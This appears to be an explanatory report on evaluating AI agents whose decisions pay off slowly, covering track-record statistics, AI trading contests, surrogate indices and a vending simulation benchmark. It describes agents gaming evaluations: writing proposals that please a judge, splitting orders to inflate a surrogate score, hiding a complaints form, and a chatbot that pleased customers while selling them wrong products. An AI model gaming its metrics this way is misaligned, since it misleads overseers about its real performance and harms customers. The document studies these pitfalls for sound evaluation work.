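The check on conditional probabilities did well on both sets of questions. The others were less dependable, and all ten together were only slightly more informative than an exam unrelated to forecasting. Better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate, which explains part of the correlation. The 0.92 figure also probably overstates how well the method works, since it is the best result from ten checks on a small group of forecasters.

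A forecaster can pass these checks and still be wrong. One that gives every contract a 90% chance of making money and a 10% chance of not making money is consistent, even if only half of them make money. Answering 50% to everything passes seven of the ten checks. Paleka and colleagues also built a program that adjusted a model's forecasts to remove inconsistencies. The adjusted forecasts did better on the checks the program targeted, but did not reliably improve on other checks or become more accurate. So consistency checks may help an evaluator reject a bad forecaster, but they are much less useful once a developer trains the forecaster to pass them.

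The method is also unproven over long periods. Paleka and colleagues tested it on questions that resolved within a few months, then published 3,000 checks on forecasts for 2028. They expect the link with accuracy to hold for those forecasts too, but nobody can confirm that yet.

### Validating a judge before relying on it

An evaluator can test a judge on old decisions whose results are already known. Suppose a company wants an AI model to assess the supplier contracts that its purchasing agent signs. It could collect contracts that its managers signed three years ago, remove everything written after each signing date, ask the model to predict each contract's profit and compare the predictions with the accounts. The company should use private records, or events from after the model's training data ends. Otherwise the training data may include news of a supplier's bankruptcy, and the model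 could appear to have predicted it.

A company should compare the model's predictions with those of a simple formula, as well as with chance. The acquisition study found that a short list of public facts did better than the market, and a company may find the same with its contracts. If a formula using the price, the contract length and the supplier's credit rating predicts profits as well as the model does, the company should use the formula, which is cheaper and easier to inspect.

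The company should also sort its old contracts by when the deciding evidence appeared, as Pan and colleagues did with their forks. A judge may be very good at spotting a price far above the market rate but useless at predicting how a supplier will behave in a shortage, and an average over both kinds of contract would hide the difference. When agent A cuts maintenance, a judge who has the manufacturer's service schedule can probably foresee the breakdowns on the first day. It is harder to foresee how many customers will leave because of A's price rises, unless the judge has records of earlier price rises in similar branches.

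Some tests can reveal whether a judge is rating the decision or the agent behind it, which is the problem with acquirers' share prices:

- Multiply the size of a small contract by ten. A forecast of its profit in dollars should grow by roughly the same factor.
- Remove the agent's name and past results. If the forecast changes a great deal, the judge was relying mainly on the agent's reputation.
- Add that the company cancelled the contract before it began. The predicted gain or loss should disappear, apart from any cancellation fee.

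A judge can pass all of these tests and become unreliable later. If a developer uses its scores to train the agent, the agent may learn to write proposals that score well with the judge, so the company should repeat the validation on decisions by the newly trained agent. It should also follow a random sample of decisions for the full window, because following up only the ones that look suspicious would miss bad decisions that the judge scored highly. If the company carries out only what the judge approves, it will never learn which rejected proposals would have turned out well. It can find some of these by going ahead with a few small contracts that the judge rejected.

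## How long a record separates skill from luck?

An agent with no skill will beat even a perfect baseline about half the time, so the evaluator needs a record long enough to distinguish skill from chance. Investors face the same problem when choosing fund managers and usually use the Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above that of a safe investment, divided by the volatility (standard deviation) of those returns. A fund that beats a safe investment by an average of 10% a year, with a volatility of 20%, has an annual Sharpe ratio of 0.5.

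The ratio converts easily into a t-statistic. As *Performance Estimation with the Sharpe Ratio* sets out, t is the ratio multiplied by the square root of the number of observations, so for annual figures

t ≈ annual Sharpe ratio × √(years observed)

| True annual Sharpe ratio | Years until t averages 1.96 | Years for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 15 | 31 |
| 1 | 4 | 8 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 |

The middle column is the usual rule of thumb, but it gives a statistical power of only about 50%. After four years, about half of the agents with a true ratio of 1 will fall short of the 1.96 threshold because of slightly bad luck. *How to Use the Sharpe Ratio*, by López de Prado, Lipton and Zoonekynd, lists neglect of power among five common errors.

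The same arithmetic applies outside trading. Suppose an agent earns a shop $1,000 a month more than the old manager would have, while unrelated events typically move monthly profit by $5,000. The ratio of the gain to these swings is 0.2 monthly and about 0.7 annually, so the average t-statistic reaches 1.96 after eight years.

A short record also makes a significant result less trustworthy. Suppose that 10 of 100 trading agents have a true ratio of 1 and the other 90 have no skill. After four years, about five skilled agents pass the test, and about two unskilled ones pass by luck. After five and a half months, about two unskilled agents still pass but only one skilled agent does, so an agent that passes is more likely to be unskilled than skilled. An agent also needs a measured ratio of at least 2.9 to pass that early, so even the skilled agent that passes will look about three times better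 than it is.

### When losses are rare and large

These figures assume that returns follow a normal distribution. Bailey and López de Prado, in *The Sharpe ratio efficient frontier*, drop that assumption and calculate a minimum track record length, the number of observations an evaluator needs before concluding that the true ratio is above some threshold SR*:

n = 1 + [1 − γ₃ × SR + (γ₄ − 1)/4 × SR²] × (Z/(SR − SR*))²

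SR is the measured ratio per observation, such as per month. Z is 1.645 for 95% confidence that the ratio is higher than the threshold. This is a one-sided test, which needs less data than a two-sided test, where Z is 1.96. The skewness, γ₃, is zero for a normal distribution and negative when losses are rarer than gains but larger. The kurtosis, γ₄, is 3 for a normal distribution and higher when extreme results are more common (fat tails). Negative skewness and fat tails both increase the length of record needed.

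López de Prado (2017), in *The Sharp Razor*, gives the example of a fund with two years of monthly returns and a high annual ratio of 1.59. If its returns were normally distributed, the formula would require about 15 months of data. But the fund's skewness of −2.4 and kurtosis of 10.2 raise the minimum to about 35 months, so two years is too short. Adding or removing one large loss would change the fund's average a great deal.

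The formula uses skewness estimated from the same record the evaluator is judging, so it can't account for a loss that hasn't happened yet. Suppose an agent sells insurance against a crash that comes in one year out of ten. It has a 73% chance of going three years without a crash, and its record will then look smooth and profitable. An agent that saves money by skipping safety inspections can produce the same kind of record. In both cases the evaluator will learn more from the agent's decisions than from its returns.

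The length of record needed also depends on the threshold an agent must beat. With normal daily returns, a measured annual Sharpe ratio of 2 takes about eight months to distinguish from zero, but 2.7 years to distinguish from 1. Evaluators therefore need a longer record to show that an agent beats a competent alternative than to show that its ratio is above zero. Even with a threshold of zero, López de Prado finds that the minimum record ranges from 1.6 to 122 years among hedge fund indices with data from 2000 to 2011.

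### One large effect or many small ones

An effect that arrives all at once is much easier to detect than one that arrives gradually. Kothari and Warner calculate that if an event raises share prices by 10% on a single known day, a sample of six stocks is enough to detect it practically every time. If the same 10% is spread over six months, even a sample of 200 stocks will detect it only 65% of the time.

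The difference comes from noise. An average stock in their data has a daily standard deviation of 5.3%. Averaging over six stocks reduces one day's noise to about 2.2%, so a 10% effect is more than four times the noise. Over the about 126 trading days in six months, the noise in one stock's total return grows to about 59%. Averaging over 200 stocks reduces it to 4.2%, so the same effect is only 2.4 times the noise.

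Kothari and Warner call these figures "back of the envelope" estimates because they assume that all the stocks are equally volatile and that their returns are independent. Volatility alone makes a large difference. Detecting a one-day effect of 1% with 90% power takes 21 stocks from the least volatile tenth, while detecting an effect of 5% takes 60 from the most volatile tenth.

When an AI agent renegotiates a rent, the effect is like the one-day event because it appears in one line of the accounts from a known date. Better customer service adds a little to many sales over many months, like the gradual event. Decisions that pay off slowly are awkward to evaluate because they need a long window to avoid truncation error, but over a long window their effects are also the hardest to distinguish from noise.

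### More decisions instead of more years

Few companies can wait four or eight years to learn whether an agent is skilled, and they would probably have replaced the model long before then. Measuring more often barely helps. For a fund with a Sharpe ratio of 1, López de Prado puts the minimum record at 2.90 years with monthly returns, 2.75 with weekly returns and 2.71 with daily returns. Daily returns give more data points, but each day's average gain is tiny compared with its noise.

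More decisions can greatly shorten the record needed if their results are independent. If the agent that earns an extra $1,000 a month runs ten shops instead of one, and the shops' results vary independently, t averages 1.96 after about ten months instead of eight years.

Correlation soon uses up this advantage. If the average correlation between the results is ρ, then n of them carry only as much information as

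n/(1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.2 between shops, perhaps because they share customers and weather, ten shops are worth 3.6 independent shops and the wait is 27 months. Adding shops can never bring it below 19 months, because the formula levels off at 1/ρ, which is five. For the correlation of 0.02 that finance researchers find between companies' one-year abnormal returns, the ceiling is 50, and 1,000 companies are worth 48.

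An agent can make its own results correlated. If it places 500 orders in a quarter, all on the assumption that fuel prices will fall, the orders amount to a single test of its judgement about fuel prices. Buying decisions that rest on separate facts, such as the quality of one supplier's tomatoes and the reliability of another's deliveries, come much closer to being separate tests.

### AI trading agents over two decades

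Most published tests of AI trading agents have been far too short by these standards. *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?* (Li, Kim and colleagues, 2026) lists the earlier evaluations. TradingAgents was tested for three months on three stocks, FinMem for six months on five, FinAgent for six months on six, and FinCon for eight months on eight. The longest test listed covered two years. Many of the stocks were famous winners such as Tesla and Amazon, which researchers could pick only because they already knew how those companies had done.

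Li and colleagues built a testing system called FINSABER to see whether the reported advantages would last. It replays historical prices, news and company filings to an agent, which decides each day whether to buy, hold or sell a stock. They tested two agents with public code, FinMem and FinAgent, using OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini.

FinMem's developers reported a gain of 23.3% on Microsoft shares between October 2022 and April 2023. In a later test that ran two months longer, FinMem lost 22.0% on the same shares, and its Sharpe ratio on Netflix fell from 2.02 to −0.48.

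The extra two months can't fully explain the difference, though. The longer test's figures come from a different paper, and going from a 23.3% gain to a 22.0% loss would take a fall of 37%. FinMem's largest fall at any point in the longer test was 29%, so it must already have been doing worse in the first six months than it did in the original test. When Li and colleagues repeated the original six months, FinMem gained 12.8% on Microsoft with GPT-4o and lost 7.1% with GPT-4o-mini. A single six-month run therefore poorly predicts the result of another run over the same six months, let alone results in later months.

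The long tests are stronger evidence. They cover 2004 to 2024 and more than 100 stocks. At the start of each year, a fixed rule chose new stocks from the companies that were in the S&P 500 index at that time, including ones that later disappeared from the market. The table compares the agents with simply buying the same stocks and holding them, and gives annual returns with Sharpe ratios in brackets:

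| Stocks chosen | Buy and hold | FinMem | FinAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five at random | 6.7% (0.32) | −0.1% (−0.25) | 4.5% (0.09) |
| Recent winners | 9.9% (0.38) | 3.6% (0.03) | 14.0% (0.10) |

Buying and holding had the best Sharpe ratio in both rows. The agents lagged even though their models' training data probably covered much of the period, which should have helped them. FinMem also traded so often that its commissions were five to nine times FinAgent's.

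FinAgent's 14.0% return shows how much noise remains after two decades. After Li and colleagues allowed for how strongly its returns followed the market, its excess return was 6.6%, with a p-value of 0.35. An agent with no skill would get a result at least that far from zero about a third of the time. If the excess is real, reaching significance would take roughly four times as much data. Li and colleagues read the results as a failure to show skill, which is fair, but the test could easily have missed moderate skill.

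A long record can also contain very little evidence about the conditions that matter most. FinAgent's average ratio was 0.12 in bull years, when the S&P 500 rose by at least 20%, and −0.38 in bear years, when it fell by at least 20%. Buying and holding scored 0.61 and −0.28. Li and colleagues conclude that the agents are too cautious in good markets and too aggressive in bad ones. But the claim about bad markets rests on one bear year, 2008, in a sample of about 5,000 trading days from 2004 to 2023. The index fell by slightly less than 20% in 2022, so that year doesn't count. Both agents ran on models that are now old, so the study is better evidence about the earlier tests than about what a current model could earn.

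### What live contests can show

A contest with real money avoids testing models on a period they have already seen, but its results accumulate only in real time. In Alpha Arena, the best-known such contest, the AI lab Nof1 gave six models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrency futures without human help. Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026) reports that the first season lasted 17 days, from 18 October to early November 2025. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max won with a gain of 22.3%, and DeepSeek v3.1 gained 4.9%. The other four lost between 31% and 63% according to Sina, though the balances in ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* imply losses of 42% to 59%.

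The winner depended on the closing date. Datawallet's *Alpha Arena (Nof1 AI) Explained* reports that DeepSeek led at one point in the season with a gain of 46%. In a 17-day record, an agent needs an annual Sharpe ratio of about 9 for its t-statistic to average 1.96, and the highest ratio among López de Prado's hedge fund indices was 2.3. The season was therefore too short to identify even a trader who was very good by normal standards.

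The next season, 1.5, began on 20 November 2025 and lasted about two weeks. Eight models traded tokens linked to US technology stocks under four sets of rules, which produced 32 results. Only six were profitable, and the combined portfolio lost about a third of its value. Google's Gemini 3 Pro led on the first day (ForkLog, *New Season of AI Trading Tournament Kicks Off*, 2025), but xAI's Grok 4.20 won, gaining 34.6% under its best set of rules and 12.1% across all four. The season produced more results than the first season's six, but they are strongly correlated because they all come from the same two weeks and the same few technology stocks.

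Contests this short are much better at showing how models behave. Under identical instructions in season 1.5, Qwen made 1,418 trades and Grok made 158. An evaluator doesn't need years to see that Qwen was overtrading, because every trade costs a fee and the fees add up predictably. Qwen had won the first season with only 43 trades, which suggests that the habit depends on the market or the instructions as well as on the model. ThinkAdvisor (2026) found that across several contests, most models lost money, traded too much and made very different decisions when given the same instructions.

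Pooling contests also helps. Flat Circle follows 11 contests of this kind, and by its count, which Sina cites, the median model made money in only two. If the typical model had an even chance of making money in each contest, it would do so in two or fewer about 3% of the time. The contests probably overlap in dates and models, so the evidence is weaker than that figure implies, but it does suggest that a typical model loses money after costs. We can learn little from it about whether the best model has any skill.

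Nof1 acknowledges that its seasons are short and noisy. It plans to make the next one longer and to add simple baselines such as buying and holding, but that season hadn't started by late November 2026. Even over a six-month season, an agent would need a true ratio of about 2.8 for t to average 1.96.

### Stopping when ahead

An evaluator free to choose the closing date afterwards could have presented DeepSeek's temporary lead as the main result. In a long record, an evaluator can usually find some window in which an unskilled agent looks brilliant. This can happen without any intention to deceive, for instance if the evaluator sees that the first month went badly and then decides it was a "settling-in period".

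Trying many versions of an agent and reporting the best has a similar effect. LeCompte, summarising work by David Bailey and colleagues, writes that testing 45 or more versions of a strategy on five years of data almost guarantees that one will show a Sharpe ratio of 1, even if none has any skill. *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio* (Bailey and López de Prado, 2014) lowers the best version's ratio to correct for the number of versions tried. Reporting the best of 45 windows from one record also inflates the result, although the windows overlap and so offer fewer chances of a lucky result than 45 separate strategies.

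Correcting for the number of versions tested requires a longer record. With 20 independent versions, the simplest rule divides the 5% threshold by 20, which raises the required t from 1.96 to about 3. Since t grows with the square root of time, the record has to be 2.4 times as long. An agent with a true ratio of 1 would need about nine years instead of four.

Checking repeatedly and stopping at the first significant result is harder to recognise as a mistake, because the evaluator uses all the data up to that date. But each check is another chance for luck to cross the line. If an agent has no effect and the evaluator tests at 1.96 after every equal period, the chance of at least one false finding rises like this:

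| Number of checks | Chance of a false finding |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 4 | 13% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |

An evaluator who never stops checking is certain to get one eventually.

Preregistration prevents the first two problems. Before the trial starts, the evaluator records the closing date, baseline, measure of success and number of versions under test in a place where nobody can quietly change them. The evaluator can still look at other windows afterwards, but readers will know which result came from the planned test and which came from searching.

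Waiting for a fixed date can be costly if an agent is plainly losing money, so evaluators sometimes want to stop early. Sequential tests allow this by requiring stronger evidence at each check than a single test would. In the O'Brien–Fleming design, which is common in medical trials, an evaluator who checks four times needs t to exceed 4.05 at the first check, then 2.86, 2.34 and finally 2.02. The total chance of a false finding stays at 5%, and the final threshold is only slightly higher than the usual 1.96.

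Another kind of sequential test lets the evaluator check the results at any time. The evaluator starts with an imaginary $1 and each week bets a fifth of the current total, at even odds, that the agent will beat its baseline. If the agent has no skill, the bets are fair, and the chance that the total ever reaches $20 is at most one in 20. The evaluator can therefore check every week and declare the agent better if the total reaches $20. An agent that beats its baseline in 60% of weeks will take about 150 weeks on average to reach that total, so the test still needs a long record. The guarantee fails if the baseline is too low, because an agent with no skill would then win more than half of the bets.

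Neither test protects against truncation error. With enough branches, a sequential test could correctly show in month 3 that agent A's maintenance cuts and price rises were raising profits, leading the evaluator to end the trial just before the losses began. For decisions that pay off slowly, the evaluator should also set a minimum window in advance and end the trial sooner only to limit serious harm.

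## Can early results predict late ones?

An evaluator who can't wait years for late results can try to predict them from early measurements, called surrogates. Cancer researchers, for example, use tumour size in place of survival, and schools use test scores in place of adult earnings. A buyer's share price on the day of an acquisition is a very poor surrogate for the deal's later success. Other surrogates predict better, but only under conditions that are hard to check in advance.

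### When an early sign points the wrong way

A surrogate can correlate strongly with the late outcome and still mislead. In the 1970s and 1980s, doctors knew that heart-attack survivors with many extra heartbeats were more likely to die suddenly, so they prescribed drugs to suppress the extra beats. Nobody had verified that this saved lives, according to the *JCS/JHRS 2020 Guideline on Pharmacotherapy of Cardiac Arrhythmias*.

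The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested the practice. Doctors first confirmed that a drug suppressed each patient's extra beats, so the drugs would have looked successful if judged by heartbeats alone. The doctors then randomly assigned each patient to the drug or a placebo. After an average of ten months, 63 of 755 patients on encainide or flecainide had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of 743 on placebo (3.5%), according to NEJM Journal Watch.

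In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice published a condition that rules out such failures. Once an evaluator knows the surrogate, knowing who received the treatment must add nothing to the prediction of the late outcome:

E(late outcome | surrogate, treatment) = E(late outcome | surrogate)

The condition holds if the treatment affects the late outcome only through the surrogate and no hidden cause affects both the surrogate and the late outcome. It failed in CAST because patients whose heartbeat was regular because of the drug were in more danger than patients whose heartbeat was equally regular without it. An AI agent could break the condition by hiding the complaints form. Customers who complained less may have been more loyal in the past, but hiding the form reduces complaints while leaving customers just as unhappy.

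### Combining several early results

One surrogate rarely captures every way a decision affects the future. In *The Surrogate Index*, Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025) combine several surrogates into a single prediction. Suppose a company randomly assigns new customers to an AI agent or to human staff. It wants to know the profit per customer over two years but has only three months of results.

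1. The company fits the late outcome to the early results in its historical records. Suppose this gives: predicted two-year profit = $20 + 4 × (profit in the first three months) + $30 × (repeat orders in the first three months).
2. It uses this formula, the surrogate index, to predict the two-year profit from each customer in the experiment.
3. It compares the average predictions for the two groups.

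| Average per customer | AI agent | Human staff |
|---|---|---|
| Profit in the first three months | $25 | $20 |
| Repeat orders in the first three months | 1 | 2 |
| Predicted two-year profit | $150 | $160 |

The agent is $5 ahead after three months, but the index predicts that it will finish $10 behind because its customers come back less often. This prediction depends on three assumptions:

- Unconfounded treatment: the two groups must not differ systematically in anything except the treatment. Random assignment takes care of this.
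- Surrogacy: Prentice's condition must hold for all the early results taken together. If the agent wins orders by promising discounts that will cost $15 per customer next year, the early results don't show that cost, and the agent really finishes $25 behind.
- Comparability: the early results must predict the late ones in the experiment as they did in the historical records. If a new competitor has cut the value of a repeat order from $30 to $10, the agent will finish $10 ahead.

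The company can't check the last two assumptions with these data, because its historical records don't include the agent and its experiment doesn't yet include the late outcome. Athey and colleagues prove that, without surrogacy, the data are consistent with an effect of any size unless the late outcome has known limits.

### Nine years from eighteen months

Athey and colleagues tested the index on a job-training programme for welfare recipients in California. In the late 1980s, researchers in Riverside randomly assigned 4,405 people to the programme and 1,040 to a control group, then followed their employment for 36 quarters. Over those nine years, the programme raised the average employment rate by 6.4 percentage points.

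To see how early an evaluator could have known this, Athey and colleagues set aside Riverside's later results. They fitted an index to 13,725 people in three other parts of California, using early employment, earnings and welfare payments. The table compares its predictions with the average effect measured so far, in percentage points:

| Quarters of data | Average effect so far | Index's prediction for nine years |
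|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| 24 | 8.5 | 6.4 |

The programme's effect faded over time, so extrapolating from the first six quarters would have given nearly twice the true effect. The index's estimate was within 0.3 points of the true effect. It was also more precise than the estimate from the full nine years, because it leaves out chance events in later years. Athey and colleagues report that the index reduced standard errors by 35%, but their results table lists standard errors of 0.6 points for the index and 1.2 for the full experiment, a reduction of about 50%.

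A precise estimate can still be wrong, though. With one quarter of data, the index gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.5 to 1.7 points, far below the true 6.4. Athey and colleagues could tell that six quarters were enough because they already had the nine-year results. The six-quarter prediction was also easier than it looks, because those quarters are part of the nine-year average and had already contributed about 2 of the 6.4 points.

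The late results also allowed a direct test of the assumptions. Surrogacy looked reasonable from about the fifth quarter, but comparability failed. Among people with the same results over the first six quarters, those in Riverside later worked about 1.1 points less than those elsewhere. This probably had little effect on the estimated gain, because a shift that affects the treatment and control groups equally cancels out when the evaluator subtracts one from the other. Without the surrogacy assumption, the same data are consistent with anything from a loss of 18.6 points to a gain of 12.4.

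Athey and colleagues hope that researchers will build a public library of indices whose predictions have matched late results. *Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints Based on Meta-Analysis with Surrogate Indices* (2025) cautions that one accurate prediction doesn't show that an index will work in other trials.

### Nine trials in poorer countries

A broader test gave less encouraging results. Bernard, Lee and Wang (2023), in *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data*, used nine randomised trials of cash grants, deworming pills, psychotherapy and other programmes in Africa, Asia and Latin America. The trials followed people for five to 20 years. For each trial, the researchers predicted the late effects from earlier surveys and compared the predictions with the measured effects.

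The index usually underestimated the benefit. Depending on the statistical method, it fell short by an average of 0.05 to 0.07 standard deviations, roughly half of the average true effect of about 0.105. Its estimates were again precise but often wrong, with standard errors that averaged 52% of those from the trials' own late results.

Bernard and colleagues think the surveys missed some of the ways the programmes helped. Deworming might raise a child's later income through better schooling, which the surveys measured, and through better social skills, which they did not. The index would then count only the first benefit. They also blame the prediction models for pulling forecasts towards the average, but the evidence for this is weaker, because even a sound forecast of a noisy outcome varies less than the outcome does.

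An index that predicted individuals' late outcomes well was no better at predicting the programme's effect. This matters to a company that judges an index by how closely it fits old records. Age, wealth or a good location may predict who does well later without showing what the treatment changed.

Bernard and colleagues suggest treating the index's estimate as a reasonable lower bound on the true effect. That is risky for any single decision. Their own method's errors averaged −0.05 with a standard deviation of about 0.09, so nearly 30% of its estimates would be too high if the errors were normally distributed. The conditions were also unusually favourable, because the researchers fitted each index to the control group of the same trial. A company would normally have to use records from another time or place.

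There are also reasons to expect overestimates in business. *Estimating the Long-Term Effects of Novel Treatments* (2021) points out that good early results often attract further investment, which improves the late results. Suppose a company's sales staff used to visit every customer who placed two orders in the first month. Early orders will be linked to high profits in its records, but part of that profit came from the visits. If nobody visits the agent's customers, the index will overestimate the profit from them.

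### What online companies have learned

Internet companies can check surrogates more often because they run thousands of randomised experiments. Google's search-advertising team wanted to know whether people would learn to ignore ads if they were shown more of them. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, explain that ordinary long experiments gave unclear answers because the ads' immediate effect changed with seasons and software updates. These changes were larger than the slow change in users' habits.

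To solve this, the team showed two groups different advertisements, usually for about three months, and then showed both groups the same ones. Any remaining difference in how often people clicked had to come from what they had learned earlier. To avoid waiting until the end, the team also showed the new advertisements to a fresh random group each day. They compared this group with people who had seen the new advertisements for months, which let them see habits changing during the experiment.

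The same design could help judge the two agents in the branch example. If the company put both branches under the same manager after four months, the difference in their profits would start to reflect the machines agent A had worn down and the customers it had lost.

Hohnhold and colleagues then built simple models to predict the lasting change in users' habits from early measurements. The main predictor was ad quality. *Focus on the Long-Term* (2015), the paper behind their article, defines this by the ads' relevance and the quality of the pages they lead to. Google used the findings to cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about 50% over two years, and the team reports that both users and the business benefited. A short test could have supported the opposite decision, since more ads bring in more money at first. But the team had only a few long studies to learn from, and its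 models did not cover changes to page design, which the team found much harder to predict.

Netflix has checked early predictions on a larger scale. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) used the first 14 days of 200 past tests of Netflix's personalisation algorithms to predict the average result over 63 days. The early and late verdicts agreed about 95% of the time, but a rule that never found an effect would have agreed about 79% of the time, because that share of the late results was not significant. Of the changes that Netflix would have launched based on the early predictions, 79% also passed at 63 days, and none did significant harm by then. The early predictions identified 65% of all the changes that passed at 63 days.

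This is good evidence for Netflix's purpose, but the effects of many business decisions last much longer than 63 days. As in the job-training test, the late average also includes the early period. Netflix could accept missing some good changes because shorter tests let it try more of them, but a company choosing one agent to run its purchasing can't make up for a mistake that way.

*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports the conclusions of a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Most thought that an effect rarely changes sign between a short test and a long one, although its size may change considerably. When the music service Pandora tested extra advertising, some effects were more than twice as large after a year as after two months. The experts also found that a complicated index often predicts a late outcome no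 better than the simplest surrogate, which is the early value of that outcome.

The reversals they knew of tended to involve pricing, content quality, and games that get more money out of players until the players leave. Facebook, for example, removed some of the rules that kept low-quality posts, such as clickbait, out of a group of users' feeds. After a month, these users were more active than others by most measures, but after two years they were less active. Agent A's price rises and neglected maintenance are similar, so someone evaluating it can't take much reassurance from reversals being rare in general.

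### Why AI agents strain the method

None of these tests involved an AI agent running a business. Sigerson and colleagues report that an index tends to work only within one class of experiment. For example, an index learned from changes to notifications can badly mispredict the effects of changes to ranking. An index fitted to human managers' decisions may fail in the same way when an agent takes over.

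Early results can fail to predict late ones if the agent reaches the same early numbers by different means than in past cases. In the World Bank's *Using a Surrogate Index to estimate long-term treatment impacts*, the economist David McKenzie gives an example based on wage subsidies for young women in Jordan. Some women always work, some never do, and some work only while an employer receives the subsidy. In old records, women who work at 23 usually still work at 30, so an index based on those records would predict that the subsidy has a lasting effect. But the extra women working at 23 because of the subsidy will stop when it ends.

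The same mistake can happen even when the agent affects the late result only through the early one. Suppose each branch has a fixed popularity, and its late score is its early score plus its popularity. In the old records, the early score equals the popularity, so the late score is always twice the early score. If an agent raises a branch's early score by 1 without making the branch more popular, the index predicts a late gain of 2, but the true gain is 1. *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?* (Chen, 2026) uses an equivalent example to show that a hidden cause, here popularity, can make Prentice's condition fail.

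Training the agent on the index makes the index even less reliable. In the earlier formula, each repeat order adds $30 to the predicted profit. An agent that splits one order into three deliveries adds two repeat orders and raises the index by $60, even though the customer has bought nothing extra. The agent can learn to do this without intending to deceive anyone, because splitting orders is an easier way to raise its score than earning loyalty. Similarly, the shopping chatbot trained on immediate ratings learned to please customers while selling them the wrong products.

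People can also make a surrogate less predictive by trying to raise it. Sigerson and colleagues describe a team that learns from past experiments that users who are active after seven days tend to be active after 60. If the team then sends everyone a notification every seven days, more users will be active after seven days, but this will no longer predict activity after 60. Athey and colleagues make a similar point about advertisements. People who click on informative ones often go on to buy, but clickbait attracts clicks from people with no interest in the product. Adding time spent on the website to the surrogate index would reduce the error, but it would also reward an agent trained on the index for making the website slow to use.

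Simply choosing the agent with the highest index score can also favor agents that the index overrates. Suppose a company compares 20 versions of an agent that are all equally good, and the index misjudges each one by a different amount, with a standard deviation of $10 per customer. On average, the version with the highest score will look about $19 better than it is. As with a bad baseline, testing the agents on more customers doesn't shrink this error.

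Finally, an agent keeps making decisions after the early measurements end. Sigerson and colleagues note that a permanent change to a service violates the usual surrogacy assumption, because it keeps affecting people in ways the early results could not yet show. An agent may behave well for three months, then face its first shortage or receive an update to its underlying model.

### What late results can repair

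A company that keeps following its customers can correct the index as the late results arrive. Suppose 10,000 customers joined the experiment over time and the first 2,000 have now reached two years. The index predicted that the agent would finish $10 behind among those 2,000, but it actually finished $25 behind. For all 10,000 customers, the index predicts a gap of $8. Chen recommends a correction called PPI++:

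corrected effect = late effect in the finished group + λ × (predicted effect for everyone − predicted effect in the finished group)

The weight λ depends on how much the predictions reduce noise, and is close to zero for a useless index. If λ is 1, the corrected effect is −25 + (−8 + 10) = −23, so the agent is $23 behind. The correction removes the index's average error in the finished group but still uses the early results of the other 8,000 customers.

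Waiting for a test to detect a problem before making the correction would be a mistake. Chen tested the index on an email-marketing experiment with 64,000 customers. The index misstated the effect on purchases by 24.9%, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect only 7.2% of the time. A test designed to detect such problems did so in only 11% of the trials, each of which revealed the late results of a different random set of customers. The test did detect the problem in another experiment, which had 14 million users. Larger samples make smaller errors detectable, but they also narrow the index's intervals, so an error too small to detect can still make the intervals miss the true effect.

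The company can also check the index before the final results arrive, by using the first three months to predict profits after six months and after a year, then comparing each prediction with actual profits. McKenzie writes that an index of this kind tracked the job-training programme's effects after two, three and four years, which makes its nine-year prediction more credible. An agent whose methods cause trouble only in the second year would still pass the early checks.

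A company that runs many experiments can get late results more quickly from past ones. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) describes how Netflix tried a new early measure on 123 earlier tests, similar to those it planned to run, before adopting it. Such records have their own bias. Sigerson and colleagues point out that companies usually stop experiments early when the results look very bad, so they learn little about which of these would have recovered. As with contracts that an AI judge rejects, the company can let a few continue to find out, if the harm is tolerable. The workshop's experts thought that even a few long experiments were valuable for checking an index, although fitting an index from experiments alone takes at least as many experiments as the index has components.

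The PPI++ correction works only if the customers who finish first are typical of the rest. If the agent has improved since they joined, or the later customers come from a different market, the error measured on the early customers is a poor estimate of the error on the later ones. The correction is also less reliable when outcomes are rare. In one of Chen's tests with few purchases, the corrected 95% intervals contained the true effect only 85% of the time. A company that worries about an occasional lawsuit or a ruined supplier may see neither among its first 2,000 customers.

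Predicting late results from early ones is hardest when the agent is retrained. If the company discovers that the agent splits orders, it can remove the reward for doing so, but the next version may exploit another gap between early and late results that hasn't shown up yet. The company can slow this down by training the agent on one set of early measures and judging it by another, and by starting a new long-term check after each major update. But if the outcome takes two years and the agent is updated every three months, the latest complete results will always describe an agent that is eight versions old.

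## Can simulated or replayed time shorten the wait?

A company can sometimes get complete results without waiting years. An agent can run a simulated business for a simulated year before it runs a real one. An evaluator can also replay old records whose outcomes are already known. But a simulator may be wrong about how effects unfold, and a model tested on past records may have been trained on data that includes the outcomes.

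### A year of vending

In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine in San Francisco for a year. It finds suppliers, negotiates by email, sets prices and keeps the machine stocked. Suppliers may overcharge, deliver late or go out of business, and unhappy customers may demand refunds. The machine costs $2 a day, and the run ends early if the agent fails to pay for more than ten days in a row. The score is the bank balance at the end of the year, averaged over five runs. These were the leaders in September 2026:

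| Model | Average final balance |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 ± 1,074 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 ± 2,094 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 ± 1,181 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 ± 1,338 |
| Grok 4.6 | $9,047 ± 1,604 |

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, cites an estimate by Andon Labs that a strong human strategy could reach about $63,000, roughly four times Astra's balance.

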